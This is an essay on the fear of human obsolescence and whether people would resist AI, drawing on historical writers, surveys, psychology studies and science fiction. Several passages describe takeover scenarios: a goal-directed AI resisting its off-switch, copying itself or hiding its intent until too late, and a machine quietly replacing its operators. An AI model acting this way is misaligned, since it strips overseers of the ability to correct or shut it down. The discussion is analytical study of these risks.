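# Fear of Human Obsolescence and the Argument That Humans Will Fight Back

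## The argument that humans will fight back, and the steps it needs

Fear of human obsolescence is the fear that machines will make people unnecessary for work, decisions or company. Writers have voiced this fear since the age of steam, and artificial intelligence (AI) has strengthened it.

A common reply to the fear of obsolescence is the fight-back argument, which claims that human survival instinct and institutions would stop AI from surpassing or replacing people. On this view, people want to survive and have votes, courts, unions and armies to defend themselves with. If machines threatened to take over everything people do, there would be protests, then laws, and as a last resort somebody would cut the power. The argument is a prediction about people and only indirectly about machines, so someone who expects AI to become enormously capable can still accept it. It also differs from the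 view that people ought to resist, which someone can hold while doubting that they will.

### Surpassing people and replacing them

The argument joins AI surpassing people with AI replacing them, though one can happen without the other. AI surpasses people when it does a task, or most tasks, better than they can. It replaces them when it takes over roles they held, whether or not it performs those roles better. A bank that swaps its telephone clerks for a clumsy automated menu has replaced the clerks without surpassing them. Displacement is a narrower term for the loss of particular tasks or jobs to machines. Displaced clerks may find other work, so a country can have a lot of displacement without its people becoming anything close to obsolete.

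Chess is the clearest case of surpassing without replacement. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by now, as PYMNTS concluded in *Chess Learns to Live With Its Robot Overlords* (2026), no human can really compete with the best programs. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts the rating of the program Stockfish at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human. Under the standard rating formula, a gap of 800 points means that the stronger side should take about 99 points out of every 100. (The comparison is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.)

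People still play chess. Registered accounts on the website Chess.com rose from 35 million in June 2020 to over 277 million in 2026, and between July and September of that year people played nearly 2.8 billion games there (Averre, *Chess is booming*, 2026). On 24 November, D. Gukesh of India and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, both twenty, began a world championship match in Geneva with a prize fund of $2.5 million (The Indian Express, *Gukesh vs Sindarov, World Chess Championship 2026*). Carlsen won $1.45 million in prizes in 2025, and lower-ranked players can now earn money from online lessons, streaming and commentary (Veja, *O milenar jogo de xadrez descobre novas formas de atrair público*, 2026).

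Chess players banned engines during play but did not stop anyone from building stronger ones. They used engines for everything else, and masters now often play their first 10 to 20 moves from computer-checked memory. The change had drawbacks. Jacobs reports more draws at the top, and Carlsen gave up defending his title after 2021, citing a lack of motivation. But the ban works because spectators want to see a contest between two people, which a machine cannot supply however well it plays. A firm that needs its accounts done has no similar reason to prefer a person. Chess therefore lends some support to the idea that people can keep a role after machines surpass them in it, at least where the customer values the human effort itself, but none to the idea that people would stop machines from surpassing them.

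The two outcomes also call for different kinds of resistance. Stopping AI from surpassing people requires control over what companies and governments build, above all frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. A single developer who carries on can undo the effort. Controlling how employers, schools or hospitals use existing systems may be enough to stop AI from replacing people, and one country or profession can do that on its own.

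### What earlier writers thought would become useless

Versions of this fear differ over what people stand to lose. Samuel Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that a New Zealand newspaper printed in June 1863. He wrote that people were creating their own successors by improving their machines. Butler expected people to lose their supremacy but remain useful, because machines would still need them for feeding, repairs and building more machines. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be treated kindly. In the same mock-solemn tone, Butler then called for every machine to be destroyed. If that was impossible, he added, the servitude had already begun and people had accepted it.

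George Eliot's *Shadows Of The Coming Race* (1879) imagines a more complete redundancy. Its narrator watches a device at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones, and he pictures humans inventing machines that throw them "fatally out of work". Machines take over labour first, then reasoning, until even consciousness is an "idle parasite" on processes that run just as well without it. The narrator's friend Trost objects that machines are only extensions of the human body: "When we cease, they cease." The narrator answers that machines might come to supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and that people would by then have grown feeble from disuse. A few lines later, he disowns the theory as one that nobody really believes. Helen Small's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that Eliot was more prescient about the later debate over AI than about the machines,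 and the exchange with Trost supports this. People who think humans have the advantage still argue that machines depend on them, and their opponents still reply that this dependence may not last.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained the fear of obsolescence in terms of the price of labour. He wrote in *Cybernetics* (1948) that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, since no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected computing machines to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Nearly eighty years later the average person can still find paid work,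 so the fear has so far been premature, but the mechanism Wiener described does not depend on when it happens.

The German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders argued in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) that people's mental and emotional capacities had become outdated. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, explains his central idea, the "Promethean gap", which is that people can make far more than they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb, whose makers could not picture what it would do. He also described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel beside their own machines. Political Theology, in *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, describes this shame as a wish to be repairable and replaceable like a machine. If Anders was right, people might fail to resist because they could not grasp the threat, or because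 part of them sided with the machine. Dawsey, who writes as a socialist, objects that a failing common to all humanity leaves no particular group to resist, and that Anders paid too little attention to who owns the machines and profits from them.

### The five steps

Each of these writers doubted that people would or could resist, but they doubted it for different reasons. It helps to spell out the fight-back argument so that each doubt has a definite target. In its precise form, it is the claim that if AI came close to surpassing or replacing people, all of the following would happen:

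1. Notice: enough people would recognise the threat while they could still do something about it.
2. Want to resist: those people would care more about stopping it than about what AI offers them.
3. Act together: they would coordinate well enough for their efforts to add up.
4. Have leverage: they could make it too costly for those in power to carry on.
5. Make it last: whatever they won would hold against later pressure.

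People will fail to notice the threat if the change arrives in small, convenient steps that alarm no one, or if a company develops a dangerous system before outsiders know of it. Many people who expect resistance are counting on a warning shot, an AI accident or near-accident serious enough to change what people and governments are willing to do. There may be no such accident, or it may come too late to help. Eliot's narrator suggests another obstacle, which is that the more energy a being has, the harder it is for that being to conceive of its own death.

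People can also see the threat and choose not to oppose it. A worker may fear for his trade and still like cheap AI services, and a government may fear AI less than it fears a rival state that has more of it. Some people do not even think humanity should continue. A forum post, *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of respondents said that the universe would be better without humans, though it is hard to know how seriously they meant it.

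Even if many people are worried, they may fail to act together because of a collective action problem: all would gain if all held back, but each gains by going ahead. Wiener met this problem twice. He took his warning to the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American union federation, where one or two senior people were sympathetic but could get no further. Their organisations could bargain over wages and conditions but had little capacity for larger questions about the future of labour. He also considered suppressing the new science but decided against it, because scientists who held back would only leave the field to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

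Leverage is people's ability to hurt those in power by withholding work, money, votes or obedience. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. If AI can do their work, even a sincere, well-organised strike may barely hurt the employer. Some researchers expect people to lose leverage across whole societies through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. Others worry more about an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes, or about fighting among humans. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, for example, predicted a war between those who want to build superior machines and those who want to prevent it.

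The mathematician I. J. Good saw in 1970 that people might lose even the leverage of the power switch without a fight. In a passage included in the blogger lukeprog's (2012) timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good's "ultraintelligent machine" recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who do not worry about losing their jobs, and later it replaces them with robots. Each recommendation might look sensible to the managers who accept it. The story assumes that the machine would try to stay on, which is a separate dispute, but it shows how people could hold the switch and still lose the practical ability to use it.

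Finally, any victory has to last. A new government could repeal the law, a treaty could lapse, or cheaper computers could let a small group build what once took a giant company. Even a small yearly risk adds up over time. If a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving fifty years is only about 36%.

### What the chances multiply to

The argument requires all five steps, so a reader can be fairly confident in each one and still have low confidence in the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 0.8 chance of succeeding if the steps before it have succeeded. An attempt at resistance then succeeds with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With 0.9 at each step the result is 0.59, and with 0.5 it is 0.03. The whole also cannot be more likely than its least likely step. If people have only a 0.2 chance of holding enough leverage, the total cannot exceed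 0.2, however alarmed or organised they are.

Defenders of the argument have a good answer to this arithmetic, which is that people can try more than once. If one attempt has about a 0.67 chance of failing, the chance that three independent attempts all fail is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.30. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 0.70, under the same assumptions about the steps that gave a single attempt a chance of only about 0.33.

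That calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, and real attempts are unlikely to be. They take place in the same countries, against the same companies, and often for the same reasons. If the first strike fails because AI can do the strikers' work, a second strike will probably fail too. Suppose that leverage is either present for all three attempts or absent for all three, with a 0.8 chance that it is present. When it is present, each attempt needs only the other four steps and has a 0.41 chance of success, so the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 0.79. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance of leverage gives about 0.64. If all five steps are shared in this way, the second and third attempts add nothing and the figure falls back to 0.33.

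Each attempt also affects later ones. A failed campaign can leave an organisation, experience and a public that takes the matter seriously, but it can just as easily leave exhausted members and an industry that is harder to dislodge. The table shows how much such assumptions change the answer.

| Assumption about three attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, 0.8 at every step | 0.70 |
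| Leverage present for all three or for none | 0.64 |
| Every step turns out the same way all three times | 0.33 |
| People learn: 0.9 at every step after the first failure | 0.89 |
| Defeat weakens them: 0.6 at every step after the first failure | 0.43 |

Even the number of attempts is uncertain, because a failure that ended in AI takeover would make another attempt impossible. So neither 0.33 nor 0.70 settles the question. It would help to have evidence about particular steps, and about whether past failures have tended to strengthen the people who failed or destroy them.

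### Other reasons for doubting AI risk

The fight-back argument is one of many reasons people give for not worrying about AI. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts the reasons for dismissing existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity, into five families. Some people think that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will not arrive. Others think that it could not defeat humanity, that it would not want to, that researchers will make it safe in time, or that its victory would be a good thing. The fight-back argument is closest to the view that AI could not win, which includes confidence in off-switches and in the sheer number and variety of human beings. In a UK poll cited in the post, 34% of those who put the risk below 1% said that AI would not be able to defeat humanity and 35% said that it would not want to. A larger group, 61%, expected something else to destroy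 civilisation first. (The shares add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently give several reasons.)

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) gives a longer catalogue. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy oppose the sceptics and sort the arguments by the kind of mistake they see in each, so their survey is a better guide to what people have said than to who was right. Most of the remarks they collect date from the 2010s, and some have aged badly, such as the computer scientist Peter Bentley's claim that every new problem requires inventing a new algorithm. The fight-back argument has no heading of its own, but parts of it appear separately in the claims that anyone can switch off a misbehaving machine, that society has "checks and balances", and that AI will be regulated as earlier technologies were.

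Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond to the off-switch argument by saying that a system with a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. It might also copy itself elsewhere, or avoid alarming anyone until it is too late. They respond to the hope for regulation by saying that laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have worked poorly. This second reply is weaker than they make it sound, because governments never treated spam as a threat to their existence. Their survey also notes that human intervention has so far averted nuclear catastrophe, which is a better comparison for the optimist. They do not regard cooperation as hopeless, and they trust shared norms among developers more than strict oversight alone.

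Unlike the five steps, reasons for doubt can support one another. The *Taxonomy* points out that the probabilities multiply, so several doubts that are each only fairly likely can together make disaster improbable. Suppose that someone's other reasons leave a 20% chance that AI will threaten to push humanity aside. Resistance that works one time in three would cut the danger to about 13%. That reduction is worthwhile but much smaller than what people usually mean when they say that humans would never let it happen.

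## Whether people recognise the threat and want to resist it

Survival instinct is weak support for the first two steps of the fight-back argument, that people will notice the threat and that they will want to resist it. People who make the argument often rely on instinct, reasoning that a species that survived ice ages and plagues will not let machines replace it. Opinion polls are better support, at least for the first step, because large majorities in some countries already say that AI worries them.

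### What survival instinct is

Survival instinct is a loose name for reactions that evolved because they helped animals live long enough to reproduce. Fear is the main one. Someone who sees a car swerve towards her jumps before thinking. The things that trigger such fear are mostly close, sudden or painful. Parents feel it for their children almost as strongly as for themselves.

The biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964 why this protectiveness extends to relatives. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *c* is the number the helper loses. For full siblings *r* is 1/2 and for first cousins 1/8, so the gene can spread if losing one child gives a sibling more than two extra children or a cousin more than eight. For an unrelated stranger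 *r* is close to zero, so practically no benefit is large enough.

This rule gives no reason to expect an instinct to preserve the species. Selection could have produced one only if there had been many humanlike species, some with the instinct and some without, and those without it had kept dying out. Individuals are born and die far faster than species form and go extinct, so selection among individuals shapes animals much more. People do make sacrifices for nations and religions, but they learn those loyalties, which have often turned them against other people.

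If armed robots were attacking a city, ordinary fear for oneself and one's family would be enough to make people resist. Slow replacement by AI has few of the cues that trigger this fear. An AI system that takes over a company's accounts, for example, is quiet and helpful, and it hurts nobody in the room. People can learn to fear things they cannot sense, such as germs and radiation, so they might still resist without an instinctive fear. But their resistance would depend on what they believe about AI and how much they care about a distant harm.

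### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how much people care about the survival of humanity as such. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. Asked how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, they gave an average answer of 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

The researchers then adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who counts deaths will choose the first difference, because it covers four fifths of humanity, while someone who cares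 most about humanity's future will choose the second, because survivors could rebuild and only extinction makes that impossible.

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, zebras died instead of people. In another, the catastrophe killed nobody but left people unable to have children. A third version reminded participants to consider long-term consequences, and a fourth told them that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long and happy future. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they judged the step from 80% to 100% to be the greater one.

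| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. In the two public samples, every difference from the plain version was statistically significant except the American result for sterility, which narrowly missed significance.

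Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate victims and neglect the long term unless someone brings it up, which fits the account of fear above. But when the imagined catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, British participants were twice as likely to treat the end of the species as the greater loss. This suggests that people would care about humanity ending even if nobody were killed. However, the experiment only measured how people compare imaginary catastrophes, and someone can judge extinction to be the greater loss without doing anything to prevent it.

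In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. The median estimate in the first group was that extinction had a 5% chance of happening this century, and the median answer to how high that chance would have to be for extinction to come first was 30%. In a Chinese sample, the two figures were 15% and 40%.

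### Losing a job to a machine

Fear of replacement is more concrete than fear of extinction because it concerns something a person has and could lose next year. The most obvious loss is income, but a job also gives people status and part of their identity. People can lose one without the others. For example, an accountant whose insurance replaces her income might still feel useless.

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) separated the economic threat from the threat to self-worth. The Technical University of Munich's summary, *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), describes a project of 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America. Participants imagined a company replacing its staff with either new employees or robots. *People prefer their jobs to be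 taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of those who imagined watching from outside preferred human replacements, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job.

Granulo and colleagues found that this happens because people compare themselves less with machines than with other people. Being replaced by a colleague suggests that the colleague is better, while being replaced by a robot reflects less on one's worth. This is nearly the opposite of the shame beside machines that Günther Anders described. Being replaced hurt less even when the replacement was a person who relied on AI, which is a common way to lose work now. However, participants regarded robots as the greater threat to their economic future. The Rotterdam School of Management attributes this to a realisation that the gap in ability might be permanent.

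This result gives the fight-back argument mixed support. Bystanders dislike seeing machines replace people, so displaced workers might find public sympathy, but the workers themselves may be less angry than if their employer had hired cheaper people. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, thought it conceivable that employee representatives would respond more weakly to automation than to outsourcing, but he offered this as an idea for further research and the studies did not test it. The studies also compared two ways of losing a job, so they do not show that anyone was content to lose it. They date from 2019, before machines wrote essays and drew pictures. People who define themselves by such skills may compare themselves with AI more readily than warehouse workers did with robot arms.

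### Reactance and attachment

Psychologists use the word reactance for the resistance people feel when somebody takes away a freedom they thought they had. Jack Brehm, who introduced the theory in 1966, held that threatening an option makes it more attractive. An experienced employee can feel reactance when her manager tells her to do her job through a chatbot, even if she has no instinct for species survival and no theory of AI risk.

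The jobs website Glassdoor found signs of reactance in its 2026 analysis of American workers' reviews of their employers. About 20% of the negative comments on AI concerned losing jobs, 14% concerned forced or excessive use of AI tools, and a tenth concerned surveillance and automated messages from managers, as Dagens PS reports in *Anställda rädda för AI på jobbet*. These complaints don't measure reactance, but the theory would predict them. The same article cites a finding by the software company Ivanti that nearly a third of American employees who use AI at work hide it. Evidently some workers use AI without being asked to, even though many others object to having it imposed on them.

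Reactance gives the fight-back argument only limited support. People feel it when a loss of freedom is visible and somebody is to blame, so gradual, convenient adoption of AI may never provoke it. People also direct it at how an employer or school uses AI, so it may slow replacement, but it gives them no reason to care whether a laboratory trains a more capable model. A ban on AI could even provoke reactance among people who like using it.

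Some people like AI a great deal. Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily and one in ten use them for emotional support. Attachment is likely to begin with this kind of support, though the two are not the same. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown fond of it complained so loudly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. They had noticed a threat, cared about it and acted quickly together to defend an AI system. If this kind of attachment spreads, people who would miss AI systems will oppose a future campaign to switch them off.

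### What the polls find

Pollsters have found a great deal of unease about AI, at least in the United States. In a poll published by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

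In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk to the survival of humanity. That is a fair reading, but the question asks only about what AI "could potentially" do, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks very unlikely. The 38% who were very concerned are a safer guide to how many might act.

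Question wording also affects measures of general attitudes to AI. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked in September whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives, and 53% said more harm while 34% said more good. Roser compared five surveys, all with randomly recruited samples, and found more negative than positive views in each. The finding that negative views outnumber positive ones is therefore solid, although the size of the majority depends on the question.

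Americans agree less about what they fear. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone in the larger group might support stricter policing of criminals and see no need to limit what companies build. Still, 30% wanted to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted to slow down for the same reason. Only 14% wanted to keep the current pace, and 5% wanted to speed up. But 69% in the same poll thought it important to keep competing with China, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Many people must therefore want both slower development and continued competition with China.

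In 2026 Ipsos surveyed 32 countries and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Americans are among the more pessimistic. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, also by Ipsos, reports that 35% of them call AI's current impact on society negative and 10% call it positive, while most of the rest call it mixed. Worry in one region does little to prevent AI from surpassing humans, because a nervous country cannot stop an enthusiastic one from building better systems.

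Fewer people fear for their own jobs than for jobs in general. In August 2026, 27% of US workers worried that technology could soon make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier and 13% when Gallup first asked in 2017, Saad (2026) reports in Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. Among workers under 45, 34% were worried, compared with 19% of older workers, according to dpa-AFX's report of the same title. But nearly eight in ten Americans told Gallup and Bentley University that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade. Most people therefore expect other people to lose their jobs. They may be right for now, but workers who think their own jobs are safe have less reason to join a fight over job losses.

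Glassdoor's reviews are useful because nobody prompted workers to mention AI. The company searched American reviews for words such as "AI", "GPT" and "LLM". Of the mentions in 2026 reviews, 53% were negative, 43% positive and 4% mixed, according to InfoCom's *Οι εργαζόμενοι συνδέουν την AI με απολύσεις, burnout και ανασφάλεια* (2026). In 2019, 81% were positive. Corporate leaders were the most favourable group, at 67% positive, while 98% of the comments by insurance claims adjusters were negative. A third of Generation Z, the youngest workers, spoke well of AI, compared with 47% of those born between 1965 and 1980, according to CBS News's *Younger workers are more scared of AI than older employees, survey finds*. Only 2.3% of all reviews mentioned AI.

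### Whether worry leads to action

People can tell a pollster they fear AI without giving it up, and a population can evidently become more afraid of AI and more dependent on it at the same time. Between spring 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, while the share using it for research rose from 37% to 51% (Quinnipiac figures, reported in HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*). Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, and named this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Neither result proves that the people who worry are the same people who use AI heavily, because both are averages.

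People can consistently use AI and want limits on it, just as drivers can want speed limits. A single person who gives up chatbots falls behind her colleagues and doesn't change the industry. Effective resistance depends on whether worried people vote, organise or give money, and their doubts about their own power discourage them. Coleman and colleagues asked participants who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a seven-point scale, participants gave governments 5.8, companies 4.9, social movements 4.0 and ordinary citizens 3.0. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks on his route, told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control it.

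People like Theusch may be leaving resistance to institutions, which the fight-back argument allows. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 survey, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But in the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither major party on the issue, so many of those who want the government to act have no obvious way to vote for it.

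Making the danger look more serious may not help either. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The comparison made human extinction seem more serious, and the median probability at which participants would make preventing it the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. But it had no clear effect on how participants then divided limited resources between extinction and five everyday issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups scored 0.64 and 0.54, a difference small enough to be chance.

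Glassdoor came closer to testing behaviour, because it could see what reviewers did next. According to InfoCom, those who listed AI among their employer's good points applied for other jobs on the site 47% less often in the following month. Attitudes to AI are therefore correlated with some kind of action. But the reviewers who criticised AI were also six times as likely to mention layoffs, so a failing company could explain both the criticism and the job search. Looking for another job is also a way to leave a workplace and does little to change it.

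A movement does not need most worried people to act. The 30% of Americans who would halt powerful AI until someone has checked its safety amount to roughly 80 million adults. If one in a hundred of them acted, that would be 800,000 people. Concern this broad makes large-scale resistance possible, but those who acted might not all want the same thing, since some would be defending their jobs and others the survival of humanity.

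### Sleepwalk bias

Polls taken in calm times may also not predict well what people do in an emergency. Stefan Schubert, who later led the extinction experiments, suggested in a 2016 forum post, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, that forecasters tend to underestimate how far people will go to avoid a disaster. He called this error sleepwalk bias. One of his examples was Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to head off a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental collapse or exhausted resources, or expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored the year as two digits. Schubert argued that people saw these dangers coming and worked hard to prevent them.

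He suggested two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. Forecasters also blur the difference between predicting what will happen and warning what will happen unless somebody acts. A flat prediction of disaster may frighten people more than a conditional warning, but if it frightens them into preventing the disaster, the prediction turns out wrong and the forecaster looks foolish, even though the prediction was useful.

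A commenter replied with examples of disasters that people had every chance to avoid. Diplomats had more than a month to settle the crisis before the First World War and failed. Germany invaded the Soviet Union although its generals had resolved never again to fight on two fronts. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet its crew sent lifeboats away partly empty. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders took reckless risks, believing that the authorities had recessions under control. Schubert answered that he had never denied that people sleepwalk into disasters, but had claimed that observers expect it more often than it happens. He was unsure whether the commenter's cases involved mistaken forecasts or only bad outcomes.

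Another commenter pointed out that settling the matter would require a representative sample of warnings and their results, and nobody in the discussion had one. Schubert's examples are open to dispute. For example, Russia's ruling class did not avert a bloody revolution. The historical record is also bound to overstate how often humanity averts disaster, since no one would be left to record a failure to prevent extinction.

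Schubert's list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely is more useful than the examples on either side. People are more likely to fail to respond if the catastrophe arrives too fast, if it is hard to observe or uncertain, or if voters care more about immediate problems. Conflict, free-riding and unexpectedly hard technical problems also make failure more likely. Nearly all of these conditions were absent for the year 2000 bug, which had a fixed date and a known repair, and each company gained by fixing its own computers whatever its rivals did. The threat from AI has no fixed date, and a company that holds back may lose business to one that does not. Americans already worry about AI, but they rank extinction low, which suggests that everyday problems could still crowd it out, though a serious accident might change that if it came in time.

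Schubert offered sleepwalk bias as one reason to be somewhat less pessimistic about existential risk, but said stronger reasons on the other side could outweigh it. He added that people who study such risks might already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also warned against complacency, because optimistic predictions can be as self-defeating as pessimistic ones. For example, voters who are sure that other people will stop AI in time have less reason to help them.

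## What science fiction leads people to expect

Humanity has faced machines that threatened to replace it only in fiction. People who feel sure about how such a conflict would go may be relying on films and novels without noticing. In the most famous films, the machines attack openly and people fight back. In several other works the machines win, and in one of them people hardly fight at all.

### Six stories about machines

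The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* The table compares it with five later works.

| Work | How the danger shows itself | What the machines want | How people respond | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (play, 1921) | Cheap artificial workers revolt | To take people's place as masters | A last stand in the robot factory | The robots |
| "With Folded Hands" (story by Jack Williamson, 1947) | Robots offer free help | To keep people safe | Most accept; a few resist | The robots |
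| *Dune* (novel by Frank Herbert, 1965), in its distant past | People come to depend on thinking machines | Herbert says little about this | A holy war, then a ban | People |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (film, 1970) | A defence computer starts giving orders | To end war by ruling the world | Secret sabotage | The computer |
| *The Terminator* (film, 1984) | Nuclear war, then killing machines | To remove a threat to themselves | Guerrilla war | People |
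| *The Matrix* (film, 1999) | Almost nobody can see it | To use human bodies as a source of energy | A small underground resistance | Undecided; a truce in the sequels |

*The Terminator* fits the fight-back argument best. An American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt the survivors. The threat is obvious to everyone, and the survivors organise under John Connor and win. Skynet sends a cyborg back in time to kill Connor's mother only because it has lost. But even in this story, people recognise the danger too late to prevent the war, and billions die before the survivors win.

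Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is nearly the reverse. Its robots, the humanoids, arrive in an ordinary town with one instruction, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Almost anything a person enjoys could cause harm, so they forbid it, and, as lukeprog notes, they lobotomise people who resist. The townspeople let them in because the service is excellent and free. By the time the main character wants the humanoids gone, they run everything, and he ends the story with nothing to do, pretending to be happy. The humanoids never hate anyone or declare war, so the townspeople never get a clear signal to fight.

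In *The Matrix*, machines keep people unconscious in pods and feed their minds a simulation of everyday life, so most don't know they have an enemy. Humanity lost the war against the machines long before the film begins, but audiences remember the few rebels who escape and fight.

In *R.U.R.* and *Colossus*, people see the danger and still lose because they lack leverage. Čapek's robots do the world's work, and governments have armed them as soldiers. The factory's managers have one thing left to bargain with, the secret formula for making more robots, and then learn that the director's wife has burned it. In the film *Colossus*, the American government has given a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and sealed it inside a mountain so nobody can tamper with it. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch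 missiles until the governments restore it. In the 1966 novel behind the film, the superpowers are racing each other to build such machines, and lukeprog thought such a race might be a particularly likely way for a takeover to begin.

Only *Dune* deals seriously with making a victory last. Its characters look back on the Butlerian Jihad, a war against thinking machines whose name recalls Samuel Butler's call to destroy every machine. The war led to a religious ban on building machines that imitate the human mind, which still holds some ten thousand years later. For a real ban to have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, its risk of collapse could be no more than about 0.007% a year. In the original novel, one character explains that people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, and that other people who owned machines then enslaved them. This makes the novel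 less clearly a story of people against machines than its reputation suggests. The war against a machine emperor comes from prequels that Herbert's son co-wrote decades later.

Two of the six works end in a clear human victory, and only one of those two has an enemy that reveals itself by attacking. Six famous titles are not a representative sample of science fiction, but they show that someone who expects a visible enemy and a human victory is drawing on some stories and overlooking others.

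### How a story could change what people believe

Media researchers have two main accounts of how fiction might affect belief. In the first, cultivation, someone who watches hundreds of hours of television gradually comes to see the real world as similar to the one on screen. If this is right, people who watch a lot of science fiction should think differently about AI from people who watch little. In the second, narrative transportation, a viewer who is absorbed in a film is less inclined to argue with it, and so may accept its lessons more easily. If so, a single gripping film could affect beliefs more than years of films watched with little attention.

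Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, described another way fiction can shape expectations, which doesn't require people to believe the story. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They treated these stories as historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, though they did not think the films were prophecies. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same. Someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of a fictional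 character.

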